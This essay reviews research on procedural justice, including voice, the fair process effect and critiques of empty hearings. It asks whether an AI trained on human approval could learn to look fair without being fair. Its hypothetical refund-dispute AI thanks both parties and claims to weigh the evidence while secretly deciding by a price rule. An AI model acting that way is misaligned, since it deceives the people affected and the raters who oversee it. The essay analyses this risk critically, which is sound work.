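# When AI trained on human approval learns to look procedurally fair rather than be fair

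## What is the difference between looking fair and being fair?

Procedural fairness, which psychologists usually call procedural justice, is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. Systematic research on it began in the early 1970s, when the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged simulated legal disputes. *Procedural Justice*, a history of the field by Bobocel and Gosse (2015), reports that disputants preferred procedures that let them present evidence, even when a third party decided the verdict. Psychologists call this chance to put one's case before a decision "voice". They have also repeatedly found that people accept an outcome more readily when they think the procedure was fair, which is known as the fair process effect.

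If people accept decisions because the process seems fair, a decision-maker can gain by merely making it seem fair. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of research in law and psychology, describes a case that a colleague observed during a study of civil lawsuits. The lawyers had negotiated a settlement before a judge without their clients present, and the plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse it because she wanted a court to hear her. The judge put on a robe and gave her the witness chair in a courtroom with no audience. She told her story and then agreed to the terms the lawyers had already settled.

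AI systems raise the problem in a new form because developers train them partly on human approval. A system trained this way might learn to look as if it is giving people a fair hearing without considering what they say.

### One refund dispute, decided two ways

Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI to settle disputes between buyers and sellers. Its policy is to refund buyers if an item doesn't arrive in the condition the seller described. A buyer pays $180 for a used camera that the seller listed as working. She reports that the shutter was jammed on arrival and attaches a video of the fault, filmed on the day of delivery. The seller replies with a photograph he took with the camera the day before he shipped it.

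One version of the AI refunds every claim under $100 and refuses every other claim, whatever evidence the parties send. It thanks both parties for their patience, restates the buyer's account and then the seller's, acknowledges how frustrating the matter must be, and assures them that it has weighed both sides carefully. Then it refuses the refund because the claim is for $100 or more. The video and the photograph have no effect on the decision.

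The other version is curt. Its letter has two lines, one granting the refund and one citing the video. It doesn't thank anyone or mention the seller's photograph. But the evidence decides the case. If the seller had pointed out that the serial number in the video belonged to a different camera, the curt version would have denied the refund.

The thanks, the restated arguments and the claim to have weighed both sides are fairness cues, or visible signs of a fair procedure. A cue can be honest. People take a restated argument as a sign of listening because judges who have listened often do restate it. Perceived fairness is how fair the people affected, or observers, say a procedure was when asked. Substantive fairness is whether the procedure does what its cues suggest, meaning that relevant submissions can change the decision, like cases get like treatment, and there is a way to correct errors.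 A survey of buyers and sellers can't establish substantive fairness, and the courteous version lacks it even if every customer praises the procedure.

Outcome correctness, which is separate from both looking fair and being fair, means that the decision is right by the facts and the applicable rule, whoever benefits. If the buyer dropped the camera herself and then filmed the damage, the courteous version's refusal is correct by luck, and the curt version's refund is a mistake, even though its procedure was much better. Thibaut and Walker held that fair procedures and fair outcomes are independent in this way in the courtroom, where, as Bobocel and Gosse put it, a flawed procedure can still convict a guilty person. Luck matters less over thousands of disputes, because a rule based on price will be right only as often as price happens to track who was at fault.

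Outcome favourability, finally, is whether the decision gives a party what that party wanted. A refund is favourable to the buyer and unfavourable to the seller, whether or not it is correct. It needs a separate name because it affects what people say about procedure. Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, interviewed Chicago residents about their recent dealings with the police and the courts, and found an average correlation of 0.34 between how favourable the outcome was and how fair people judged the outcome and the procedure to be. The correlation is modest, and Tyler concluded that people were making distinct judgments. Still, a losing buyer may complain of unfairness mostly because she lost.

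"Substantive" in this sense is the opposite of "perceived". Lawyers more often use it as the opposite of "procedural", where substance is the content of a decision and procedure is how the decision is reached. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, an Albany Law Review article, groups "substantive justice" with the attainment of truth as things that fair procedures may help to secure, and MacCoun writes of outcomes that might be "substantively unfair". A lawyer could therefore call the refund to the cheating buyer a substantive injustice. In the vocabulary above, the curt version's procedure was substantively fair and its outcome was incorrect.

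Computer scientists have similarly distinguished between whether people consider a process fair and how it works. In 2018 Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defined the process fairness of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, as the fraction of users who consider it fair to use every one of the program's inputs. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that this leaves out what the program does with the inputs. A model trained on a sensitive attribute such as race or sex, they argue, does not necessarily decide unfairly. They instead define procedural fairness by whether the decision logic is consistent across individuals or groups. That is closer to substantive fairness, but it covers only part of it. The courteous version would probably pass because it applies its price rule to everybody alike, even though the evidence cannot affect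 its decisions.

### Six rules and three criteria

The most influential list of what makes a procedure fair comes from the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal. His *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980) sets out six rules: consistency, bias suppression, accuracy, correctability, representativeness and ethicality. Bobocel and Gosse describe most of Leventhal's ideas as speculative when he published them, though later studies have supported the rules. Leventhal offered the rules as criteria by which people may judge a procedure, but an auditor can also check whether the procedure in fact meets them.

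Tom Tyler and Allan Lind proposed a shorter list in 1992. They reasoned that people depend on groups and authorities that could neglect or exploit them, and so look to procedures for information about where they stand. In their view, people attend to the neutrality of the procedure, the trustworthiness of the authority's intentions, and signs of their own standing in the group. The first two overlap with Leventhal's rules. Standing was the distinctive addition, according to MacCoun, and authorities convey it by treating people with politeness, dignity and respect.

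The buyer with the jammed shutter has one letter to go on. The table sets out how far it gets her.

| Rule or criterion | What it requires | What she can see in one letter | What a proper check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment across people and over time | Almost nothing | Many similar cases, or the decision rule |
| Bias suppression | No influence from self-interest or narrow preconceptions | Only open favouritism | Many cases compared by type of party, or the decision rule |
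| Accuracy | As much good information and informed opinion as possible | Which evidence appears, not which evidence counted | The decision rule, or similar cases with different evidence |
| Correctability | A way to change or reverse wrong decisions | An offer of appeal | The record of what appeals achieve |
| Representativeness | Regard for the concerns of everyone affected | A restatement of those concerns | The decision rule, or cases in which those concerns differ |
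| Ethicality | Conduct in line with prevailing moral standards | Courtesy | The decision rule, to see whether the stated reasons are the real ones |
| Neutrality | An unbiased and proper process | An even tone | The same as for bias suppression |
| Trustworthiness | Good intentions towards the parties | Signs of effort and concern | Conduct over many cases |
| Standing | Polite treatment and respect for a person's rights | The politeness, in full | The decision rule, for the respect for rights |

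Politeness is the only item the buyer can fully judge from the letter. An offer of appeal is also informative, though an appeal decided by the same price rule would be worthless. For everything else, the buyer has either a cue or nothing, and the courteous version can produce every cue without changing its price rule.

Tyler's survey suggests that people rely on what a single encounter reveals. He surveyed 652 people who had called the police, gone to court or been stopped by an officer in the previous year, and estimated how much each criterion contributed to their judgment that the procedure was fair, holding the others constant. How hard the authorities seemed to have tried to be fair contributed most, with a weight of 0.30 (zero would mean no separate contribution). Honesty followed at 0.23 and ethicality at 0.21. Tyler measured ethicality by asking whether the officials were polite and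 showed concern for the person's rights. Consistency had a weight of 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This surprised Tyler, since four earlier studies had found consistency to be the main criterion. One explanation he offers is that citizens lack the information to compare cases. Someone who called the police about a noisy neighbour can't easily compare the result with another person's speeding stop. Without comparisons, people rely on what they can judge from one experience, such as whether the official behaved decently. They also guess at the official's motives, though Tyler notes that such guesses are unreliable when based on a single interaction. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* argues that people use the fairness of court procedures to estimate whether the court found the truth. If so, someone who mistakes courtesy for a fair procedure may also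 take it as a sign that the result is correct.

These numbers support only limited conclusions. They are correlations between answers given in the same telephone interview, in one American city in 1984, and only 18 per cent of the encounters involved a dispute between two parties. Where there was a dispute, the chance to state one's case became the most important criterion. Consistency also seemed to count for somewhat more, though that difference was not statistically significant. Tyler also points to defendants in prison as an exception. Interviews suggest that they know a good deal about how police and courts usually behave, and judge their own treatment against it. In the marketplace, a seller who has had 300 disputes could similarly notice that he never loses a case over $100, which a buyer with one dispute could not.

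Researchers can therefore study the gap between cue and substance without first settling what a just distribution of refunds would be. MacCoun proposes examining separately how procedural cues relate to what people believe about the process and how those cues relate to what actually determines the outcome. In the courteous version, the cues may be strongly linked to people's beliefs but have no link to the outcome.

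### How developers train an assistant

The AI in the refund example would most likely be a language model that its developer trained as a general assistant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and it picks up how judges, mediators and complaints departments write. In fine-tuning, the developer gives it example answers to imitate. The developer then uses approval training, which is any training that rewards a model for outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly or prefer. Typically, the developer shows raters two answers to the same request and records which one they choose. It trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the assistant to score higher with the reward model. The best-known form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

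Some papers on RLHF use "procedural fairness" to mean fairness in how developers combine raters' conflicting preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies the term to training in which majority preferences crowd out minority ones. The refund dispute instead concerns fairness to the buyer and the seller. A rater who compares two refund letters without seeing the decision rule or other cases knows little more than the buyer does about whether the decision was fair to both.

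## Do people accept decisions because they felt heard and respected?

Thibaut and Walker explained the appeal of a hearing in terms of control. They distinguished process control, a disputant's influence over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, from decision control, influence over the outcome. MacCoun describes how common procedures divide the two. People who bargain directly with each other keep both. In mediation, they give some process control to a third party but can still refuse the result. In an adversary trial, where each side presents its case through a lawyer, they keep process control but give up decision control. In a purely inquisitorial procedure, where the judge gathers the evidence and rules, they give up both. In these terms, voice is process control, and people can have it without any decision control.

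### Trials in the laboratory

*Book Review*, Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 assessment of Thibaut and Walker's work, describes an experiment in which students were accused of business espionage in a hypothetical case. The experimenters led some students to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing either way. They then tried the case by an adversary or an inquisitorial procedure and announced a verdict. Both the accused and the observers favoured the adversary trial. As Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) note, people in the early experiments saw a procedure as fairer when they had a chance to argue their case, even when the outcome was poor.

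Students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversary procedure, although French and German courts lean towards the inquisitorial model. So did students who did not yet know which side of the dispute they would be on. Thibaut and Walker also tested three features of the adversary procedure separately: having two lawyers instead of one, aligning the lawyers with the clients rather than the judge, and letting the clients choose them. Each feature raised the participants' satisfaction by the same amount. But observers responded only to the presence of a second lawyer and were indifferent to whose side the lawyers were on. This matters for approval training because a rater usually observes the dispute rather than being a party to it.

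Diamond and Zeisel doubted that students could stand in for the adult public. They also objected that the experimenters' inquisitorial procedure was at times a parody of European courts, where lawyers also propose evidence and may question witnesses. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that Anglo-American trials are superior, but still good evidence that people prefer having some say to having none. Real litigants also seem to want a say, though they don't necessarily want to do the talking. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* reports a survey of 413 people with newly filed civil cases in California, Oregon and Utah. They preferred procedures in which a third party had control and a lawyer spoke for them, and least liked those in which they would speak freely with the other side.

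People thought the adversary procedure was the fairest, but it did not clearly inform decisions better. In one of Thibaut and Walker's comparisons, MacCoun notes, it gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of the available facts than an inquisitorial investigation did. In another, the experimenters first prejudiced some decision-makers by reading them a series of cases in which similar conduct was mostly unlawful. The prejudice affected verdicts less when two opposing presenters then gave the facts, as in the adversary procedure, than when a single presenter gave all of them.

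People nevertheless treat a procedure they like as a sign of accuracy. In *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts* (1980), an experiment from the same research group, 111 male students faced a charge they knew they were innocent of. They rated the verdict as more accurate, less biased and fairer when it followed an adversary trial.

### Litigants, citizens and dismissed workers

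In the 1980s New Jersey made arbitration compulsory, though not binding, for car accident claims of up to $15,000. Officials hoped to clear a court backlog. Instead the number of hearings rose, because people who would have settled privately chose to have an arbitration hearing. Private settlements fell from 92 to 45 per cent. Litigants told researchers that giving their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or keeping costs down.

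MacCoun also reports a study of arbitration in US federal courts by Lind, Kulik, Ambrose and Park (1993), who pooled data on civil litigants in nine states. Here too the award was not binding, so a litigant could accept it or insist on a trial. The researchers estimated standardised path coefficients, which express how many standard deviations one variable moves when another moves by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay constant. Acceptance had a coefficient of 0.47 with litigants' judgment of how fair the procedure was, compared with 0.20 with the size of the award.

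Litigants deciding whether to accept an award have money at stake, so their decisions are better evidence than an opinion survey. The evidence is still correlational, because litigants were not randomly assigned to feel fairly treated. The size of an award also doesn't fully measure how welcome it is. A litigant who had expected much less might accept a modest award and describe the hearing as fair, both because the award exceeded their expectations.

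Tyler and Huo (2002) surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts, and measured whether people accepted the outcome and whether they complied. The standardised coefficients differ sharply between acceptance and compliance.

| What people judged | Link with accepting the outcome | Link with complying |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the authority | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Fairness of their treatment | 0.32 | 0.06 |
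| Fairness of the outcome | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Tyler and Huo explain the weak results in the second column by arguing that fear of force or punishment can also make people comply. A person who resents a police officer may still obey. Findings about acceptance therefore do not automatically apply to behaviour.

In some other settings the link with behaviour is stronger. Lind, Greenberg, Scott and Welchans (2000) interviewed 996 workers who had lost their jobs, and found that how the employer treated them at the dismissal was the strongest correlate of whether they filed a legal claim, stronger than the amount they expected to win. Follow-up interviews four months later suggested that feeling badly treated was more likely to have led to the claim than to have resulted from it. In a re-analysis of data from Milwaukee, suspects' views of how unfairly the police had behaved predicted later domestic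 violence better than whether the police had arrested them. These findings are also correlations. Researchers who have varied the procedure, for example in simulations of tax-paying, have confirmed that it affects compliance, but they measured people's stated intentions rather than their behaviour.

### Why being heard might matter

Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation, in which people value voice because putting their case improves their chance of a good outcome once they have given up control of the decision. Lind and Tyler instead proposed a relational explanation, in which people value voice as a sign of their standing in the group. If so, voice should keep some of its value even when it cannot affect the outcome. Researchers have tested this by letting people speak only after the decision was final.

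*Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) tested whether voice makes people expect to win, a premise of the instrumental account that nobody had checked directly. The experimenters asked 129 students to list uses for a cardboard box and promised $5 to the more creative half. Some students then had four minutes to explain why their ideas deserved a high mark. The others were told that this step was usually allowed but was being skipped, and wrote about their hometowns instead. Students given a voice had higher expectations of winning, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation. Exactly half would win whatever anyone wrote, so giving everyone a voice could not improve everyone's chances.

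The students with voice also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Their raised hopes did not explain this, since expecting to win and finding the procedure fair were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. In a second experiment, with 355 people, Hildreth and colleagues also asked whether the experience made participants feel valued. Feeling valued partly explained the effect of voice on perceived fairness when the comparison was with people the experimenters had openly denied a say, but not when it was with people who had heard nothing about having one.

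Random assignment shows that voice raised both expectations and fairness ratings. The evidence that voice raises fairness ratings by making people feel respected is weaker, because the experimenters measured feelings of respect but did not vary them. Someone who feels valued by an experimenter may call the procedure fair out of general goodwill. Because voice raises expectations, Hildreth and colleagues warn that an organisation that offers an empty hearing to placate people may end up disappointing them.

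Other evidence for the relational account comes from people on whom procedure has little effect. In a survey of union members, Huo and colleagues (1996) found that those who felt fairly treated were generally more willing to accept a supervisor's decision. The exceptions were people who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society. Presumably, you learn little about your standing from an authority's respect if you don't much care about the group it represents. Lind, Tyler and Huo found the relational pattern among students in Germany, Hong Kong and Japan, so it is not unique to the United States.

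A third account, fairness heuristic theory, came from Lind and Kees van den Bos. It holds that when people lack information about the authority or about how good their outcome is, they use the fairness of the procedure as a substitute. Experimenters have tested this by supplying the missing information. Voice had less effect when people already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, knew what others received, or learned the outcome before the procedure, though in most of these experiments it still had some effect.

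Most direct tests of the theory were done in laboratories, and MacCoun cautions that nobody knows how often the conditions in those tests arise elsewhere. They do arise in the refund dispute, because the buyer has only one letter to go on. The theory predicts that she will rely heavily on courtesy and a restated argument. This prediction assumes that she interprets such cues from an AI as she would from a person, which is a separate question.

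The instrumental and relational accounts may each hold at a different time. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) point out that both have support in the literature, and that both assume people have the same motives when they choose a procedure as when they look back on it. According to MacCoun, people in their studies chose procedures by the outcomes they hoped to get, but judged them afterwards by how well they had been treated. MacCoun suspects this is partly because people reconcile themselves to a result they can no longer change. Feedback collected after a decision would then capture the judgment in which treatment matters most.

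### When the outcome counts for more

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples and found that a fair procedure matters most to people's reactions when the outcome is bad, and the outcome matters most when the procedure is unfair. In a laboratory experiment by Greenberg (1993), for example, students did clerical work for either fair or unfairly low pay. The experimenter also varied how sound the basis for the pay was and how considerately he told students about it. Students who got both low pay and a poor procedure stole the most when they had the chance to take money.

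Another experiment in the review tested the cues at issue in the refund dispute. Korsgaard and colleagues (1995) had 109 managers work in teams whose leader either did or did not take notes, listen actively and rephrase what members had said. The leader's decision then either reflected the members' preferences or went against them. The same interaction appeared in at least one of the reactions the researchers measured. An uncomfortable implication is that signs of listening are most useful to a decision-maker with bad news to deliver.

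The review combines experiments with field surveys, and the surveys show the interaction only as a pattern of correlations. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different reactions, from theft to commitment to an employer, so they can report how regularly the pattern occurs but not its average size. They also list exceptions, including the 1974 experiment by Walker and colleagues that helped to found the field. The most important limitation is that their outcome variable combines whether people thought the outcome was fair with whether it benefited them, and neither measures whether the outcome was correct. A buyer whom the marketplace refused would count as having a bad outcome whether or not the refusal was right.

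*When Due Process Is of No Consequence* (Skitka and Houston, 2001) came closer to measuring correctness by examining whether people believed a defendant was guilty. People who had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent considered a conviction unfair even when the investigation and trial had been proper. Good procedure also didn't make an acquittal seem fair to people who believed the defendant was guilty. A second study described the defendant's death as either an execution after a trial or a killing by vigilantes. People judged a guilty man's death equally fair either way, and an innocent man's death equally unfair. Procedure affected their judgments only when guilt was ambiguous.

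This is hard to reconcile fully with the earlier work. The students in the 1980 experiment knew they were innocent, yet the type of trial still affected how accurate they thought the verdict was. MacCoun raises a similar puzzle about litigants, who presumably have strong views about the right verdict in their own cases yet still respond to how the court treats them. Knowing the truth may override the effect of procedure mainly when people see a moral wrong, such as an innocent person being convicted of murder. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended that position against critics in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*. They reported that when people had a moral stake in the outcome, their views of a procedure before the decision had little or no effect on their later judgments.

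If Skitka and Houston are right, courtesy will do little for a buyer who filmed the jammed shutter and is sure the seller cheated her. It should work better on someone who can't tell which party is honest, and a rater reading the letter often can't.

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue more generally that research on fair process has blurred the difference between how authorities actually decide and how people perceive the procedure. When they surveyed 500 journal articles in 2009, only 52 reported experiments that varied the actual procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. The rest of the 500 could show at most that people who think a procedure is fair also accept its results.

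Their own 28 experiments, all in Sweden, varied the real or described procedure and compared people who got the decision they wanted with people who didn't. In one, 312 adults imagined a decision about banning religious symbols in local schools, made either by referendum or by expert administrators. With every variable on a scale from 0 to 1, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each unit of perceived fairness was associated with 0.378 more acceptance. Multiplying these gives the procedure's effect on acceptance through perceived fairness, about 0.11. The procedure's total effect on acceptance was 0.10. Getting the preferred decision raised acceptance by 0.40 in total, of which 0.32 was direct and 0.07 arose because people who got their way also thought the procedure fairer.

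Esaiasson and colleagues estimate that, across the main experiments, a favourable outcome had about twice the total effect of the procedure. A favourable outcome raised perceived fairness in 25 of the 27 experiments, while the actual procedure significantly affected it in only 19. This weakens the field evidence, because a high coefficient for perceived fairness, such as the 0.47 from federal arbitration, may partly reflect satisfaction with the outcome.

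The researchers also gave school classes an average of $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. In one of these field experiments, an expert chose for the class, either with or without a class discussion of the options beforehand. The discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.17 but had no detectable total effect on acceptance, whereas getting the preferred decision raised acceptance by 0.18. Only 118 pupils took part, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Open unfairness had a clearer effect, lowering acceptance by 0.14 when the experimenters forced a class to vote again because they disliked the first result.

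Even in these experiments, the link between perceived fairness and acceptance is a correlation. The researchers assigned procedures at random but could not assign perceptions, and they concede that perceived fairness and acceptance probably influence each other. They also studied policies that affect many people at once, while most earlier research concerned decisions about individuals. Esaiasson and colleagues leave open whether procedure matters more in individual decisions. Their experiments varied who decided and by what rules, but seldom varied how respectfully the decision-maker addressed the people affected. An authority that tries to shape perceptions directly, with apologies and restated arguments, might therefore gain more acceptance than one that reforms its procedures and relies on people to notice.

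## Does a hearing that cannot change the decision still seem fair?

Most hearings give people some chance of persuading the decision-maker, and that chance may be the only reason people like being heard. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley removed that chance for some people by inviting them to speak only after the decision was final. MacCoun considers the experiment perhaps the most direct test of whether people can find a hearing fair when it cannot change the decision.

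### Speaking after the decision

Students took part in a simulated job in which the experimenter decided how much work they had to do. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions. Some students had no chance to say what workload they thought was reasonable. Others heard the experimenter describe a demanding workload as his tentative decision and ask for their opinions. He then settled on a workload closer to what they wanted. The rest heard him announce a workload and say it was final. He then told them he was interested in their views anyway, listened, and repeated his decision in what the researchers call "a calm and reassuring tone".

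Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke afterwards gave lower ratings, but still significantly higher than those of students who had no say.

The final workload was the same in every condition, so lighter work can't explain why students who spoke before the decision gave higher ratings. But the experimenter had started with a heavier workload for these students and then reduced it, and seeing their opinions succeed might have raised their ratings. Comparing them with students who spoke afterwards therefore doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Comparing students who spoke afterwards with students who never spoke avoids this problem, because neither group saw the workload change.

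That comparison has two complications. First, students who spoke after the decision also felt more in control than students with no say, although the experimenter had just told them nothing would change. Some of them may have called the procedure fair because they mistakenly felt they had influenced the decision. An earlier correlational study by Earley and Lind (1987) had suggested that feelings of control did not explain the effect of voice, but the experiment does not rule out that explanation. Second, the students who spoke had an experimenter who expressed interest in them and spent time listening. That attention might have produced part of the same effect even if he had asked them about something unrelated to the decision.

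In some experiments, people have also accepted less money when they could express themselves, even though doing so could not change the offer. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers* (Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska) cites two such results from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Xiao and Houser (2005) found that people accepted low offers more often when they could express themselves after the proposer had decided. Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin (2012) found that people settled for less if they had first given their opinion to the experimenter, who had no influence on the offer.

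### Rewarding a decision-maker for listening

Kleine and colleagues ran an experiment with groups of three. Two members of each group did a tedious counting task and together earned 2,000 units, worth €10. One worker completed 12 screens at a high piece rate, producing 1,800 units, and the other completed four screens at a low rate, producing 200. The third member received a fixed €5 and had to divide the 2,000 units between the workers "in a fair way". People could honestly disagree about the fair split, because the more productive worker would get 1,800 units if it was based on output, 1,500 if it was based on the number of screens, and 1,000 if it was equal.

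In some groups the more productive worker first sent the decision-maker a number for the share they considered fair. In others the worker could also add a written message of up to 800 characters, and in the rest nobody could send anything. The same worker then unexpectedly received another 1,000 units and could give any part of them to the decision-maker. Workers who could send nothing gave 103 units on average, those who sent only a number gave 210, and those who could also write a message gave 181. On average, having a voice raised gifts by about 90 per cent. The two forms of voice did not differ significantly, so letting workers state a number seems to have created as much goodwill towards the decision-maker as letting them argue their case.

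The gifts were also larger when the message had apparently achieved nothing, but the evidence for this is indirect. Workers stated a gift for each of the 21 possible divisions before they knew which one the decision-maker had chosen, and it is easier to be generous in advance than just after a disappointment. For divisions that gave them at least 35 per cent but less than half, workers who could write a message gave significantly more than workers without a voice. The effect of sending only a number narrowly missed statistical significance in that range. When the worker's share was less than a quarter, neither form of voice made a reliable difference. The decision-maker also received the message and was free to act on it, so the hearing could have changed the decision.

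The decision-makers allocated less to workers who had spoken. The average earnings Kleine and colleagues report imply allocations of about 1,290 units for workers without a voice and between 1,160 and 1,180 for workers with one. The workers who gave the most were therefore rewarding decision-makers who had treated them slightly worse, without knowing it when they chose their gifts.

After the experiment, workers who could write a message rated the fairness of the procedure in general at 7.1 out of 10, compared with 5.2 among workers who could not. Yet the less productive worker never had a chance to reply, which would break Leventhal's rule of consistency across people. When the researchers asked the more productive workers how fair the procedure was to their colleague, those who could write a message did not give significantly higher ratings than those who could not. The workers who could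 write apparently saw their colleague's position when asked about it, but they still rated the procedure as fairer overall.

These results come from 88 groups, and women account for nearly all of the effect on gifts. Women gave 107 units without a voice and 282 or 232 with one, while men gave about 100 in every condition. The researchers had not predicted a difference between the sexes, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. When the gift went to a charity instead, voice made almost no difference, with average gifts of 197 units against 184. This suggests that being heard made workers better disposed towards the decision-maker rather than more generous in general. Voice did not raise the fairness ratings in the charity version either, so the effect on gifts to the decision-maker is better evidence than the ratings.

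### When asking makes things worse

People respond differently when the decision-maker profits from ignoring them. In *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, Corgnet and Hernán-González (2011) paired a "principal", who started with 2 points, with an "agent", who started with 12. The agent could send points to the principal, who received double the number sent. Before any points were sent, each chose their preferred rule from five that set how much sending points would cost the agent. The principal could pay a small fee to see the agent's choice and then either adopt it or impose another rule.

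Agents were most generous when the principal had consulted them and followed their choice. Compared with that, they sent 28 per cent less if the principal had never asked, and 46 per cent less if the principal had asked and then ignored the answer. Agents therefore sent about a quarter less to a principal who ignored their answer than to one who never asked. One agent wrote afterwards, "Being consulted gives me a voice in their decision". Many principals apparently had a different purpose, since 42 per cent mentioned wanting to find out how much the agent meant to send.

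These percentages are harder to interpret because principals chose for themselves whether to ignore their agents. A principal who saw that an agent had picked a self-serving rule had more reason to reject it, and that agent might have sent little even if the principal had accepted the rule. Corgnet and Hernán-González designed the five rules so that an agent's choice would help reveal such intentions and they could adjust for them, but one choice from a list is a rough guide to what an agent plans to do.

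The ultimatum game shows a similar reversal. Responders in the experiment by Ong and colleagues demanded more before accepting an offer when they gave their opinion to the proposer rather than to the experimenter. Presumably they expected the proposer to take some notice.

The frustration effect occurs when people who had a voice react worse to a bad outcome than people who had none. Robert Folger described it in the 1970s, and Kulik and Clark (1993) addressed it in research on drug-testing legislation. Folger later proposed that people resent an outcome most when they can easily imagine a better one and have heard little to justify the one they got. A hearing can create both conditions. Someone who has spent an hour explaining why she deserves a refund can picture it clearly, and a refusal that doesn't address her argument gives her little justification for the outcome.

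Experiments by van den Bos and van Prooijen (2001) fit this explanation. MacCoun reports that denying participants a voice made them feel most unjustly treated when the outcome they could have had was close to the one they got. Tyler and Huo, however, found that expectations had little separate influence in their California survey. But they had to ask people afterwards what they had expected, and memories of expectations tend to shift towards what happened.

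Voice seems to raise hopes in some settings but not others. Hildreth and colleagues found that it raised them among students competing for a prize, but Kleine and colleagues found no such effect among workers. Workers who had sent a message thought they had more influence over the decision, but they expected about 1,230 units, compared with 1,334 among workers who had sent nothing. If their hopes were no higher, a low allocation would have disappointed them less than if voice had raised them. The neutral decision-maker may also have helped, because a referee with nothing to gain can disagree with someone without seeming to exploit them. No single experiment has separated these two explanations.

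People also look for signs that the listener is sincere. Bies, in *Beyond 'Voice'*, surveyed 102 employed people and found that they judged procedures fairer when they had a voice, when the decision-maker justified the decision, and when the decision-maker was sincere. The survey was small and shows only an association, and employees who already think well of a decision may be readier to believe the boss is sincere. Employees can also judge only how sincere a boss seems, so a listener who seems insincere can make a hearing seem unfair, but convincingly faked sincerity may be enough to make it seem fair.

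### Is an empty hearing a kind of bribe?

If an authority can win acceptance by listening, it has an alternative to giving people what they are owed. From their interviews with dismissed workers, Lind, Greenberg, Scott and Welchans estimated that an employer could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by ensuring that workers perceived their treatment as honest and respectful. An employer could do that by being honest and respectful, but it might also try to create the perception without treating workers that way. MacCoun describes an insurance executive who came close to asking for help with this. The executive wanted to know how to make meetings between customers and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

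Critics of procedural justice research have called the danger "false consciousness", a Marxist term for the way political and market institutions keep workers ignorant of how capitalism really works. Ronald Cohen raised it in 1985 about schemes that give employees a limited say. He argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, such a scheme may serve as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". Craig Haney made a similar argument about American law in his essay *Let Them Eat Due Process* (1991). He argued that a preoccupation with proper procedure diverts the country from confronting large and persistent inequalities. Dennis Fox (1993) argued that psychologists in the field too easily dismiss the substance of decisions and too readily assume that making authorities more legitimate is a good thing.

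Erving Goffman had described the practice long before, in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952). Confidence tricksters call their victim the mark, and "cooling" him means helping him to accept his loss and go home quietly. Goffman saw the same practice in respectable places, including the complaints departments of shops. One effective method is to give the loser a new status as consolation, as when a firm removes a failing manager by making him a vice president in name only. MacCoun notes that this closely anticipates the relational account's emphasis on standing. Calling a customer a "valued member of our community" in a letter that refuses a refund is the same kind of consolation.

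The most important reply from defenders of the research is that respect and attention are good in themselves. If people value being listened to, an authority that listens has given them something real, and critics who call them deceived are claiming to know better than they do what they should want. Given both options, litigants in New Jersey chose a hearing over a private settlement, and it would be condescending to treat that as a mistake. Fair treatment also helps people with conflicting interests live together, since no authority can give everyone what they want.

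Tyler has also said that his research describes what people accept and takes no position on whether they should. This answers an accusation of bias, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to offer a hearing that cannot change the decision. Tyler and McGraw recognized the danger of such hearings in a 1986 article, which argued that Americans learn to "focus on opportunities to speak rather than on actual control over decisions".

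There is also a psychological defence, which is that people who cannot change their circumstances often do better if they adjust to them. MacCoun cites a large body of evidence that healthy people tend to overestimate how much control they have. On this view, a litigant who makes peace with a poor settlement after telling her story is coping well. Her preferences before the hearing also may not be a better guide to her interests than her judgment afterwards. Tyler, Huo and Lind suggest that people judge a procedure more reliably afterwards because they use their experience of it rather than an exaggerated idea of their own selfishness. But if MacCoun is right that people partly reconcile themselves to the result, the later judgment is less trustworthy too.

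Respect is a good reason to listen to people, but it doesn't answer the critics' main objection. Cohen could agree that employees enjoy being consulted and still object to consultation as a substitute for higher wages. An authority usually can provide both respect and a correct decision, as when a judge listens politely and also gets the law right. When it offers only respect, which is easier to provide, people accept the substitute partly because they appreciate being heard.

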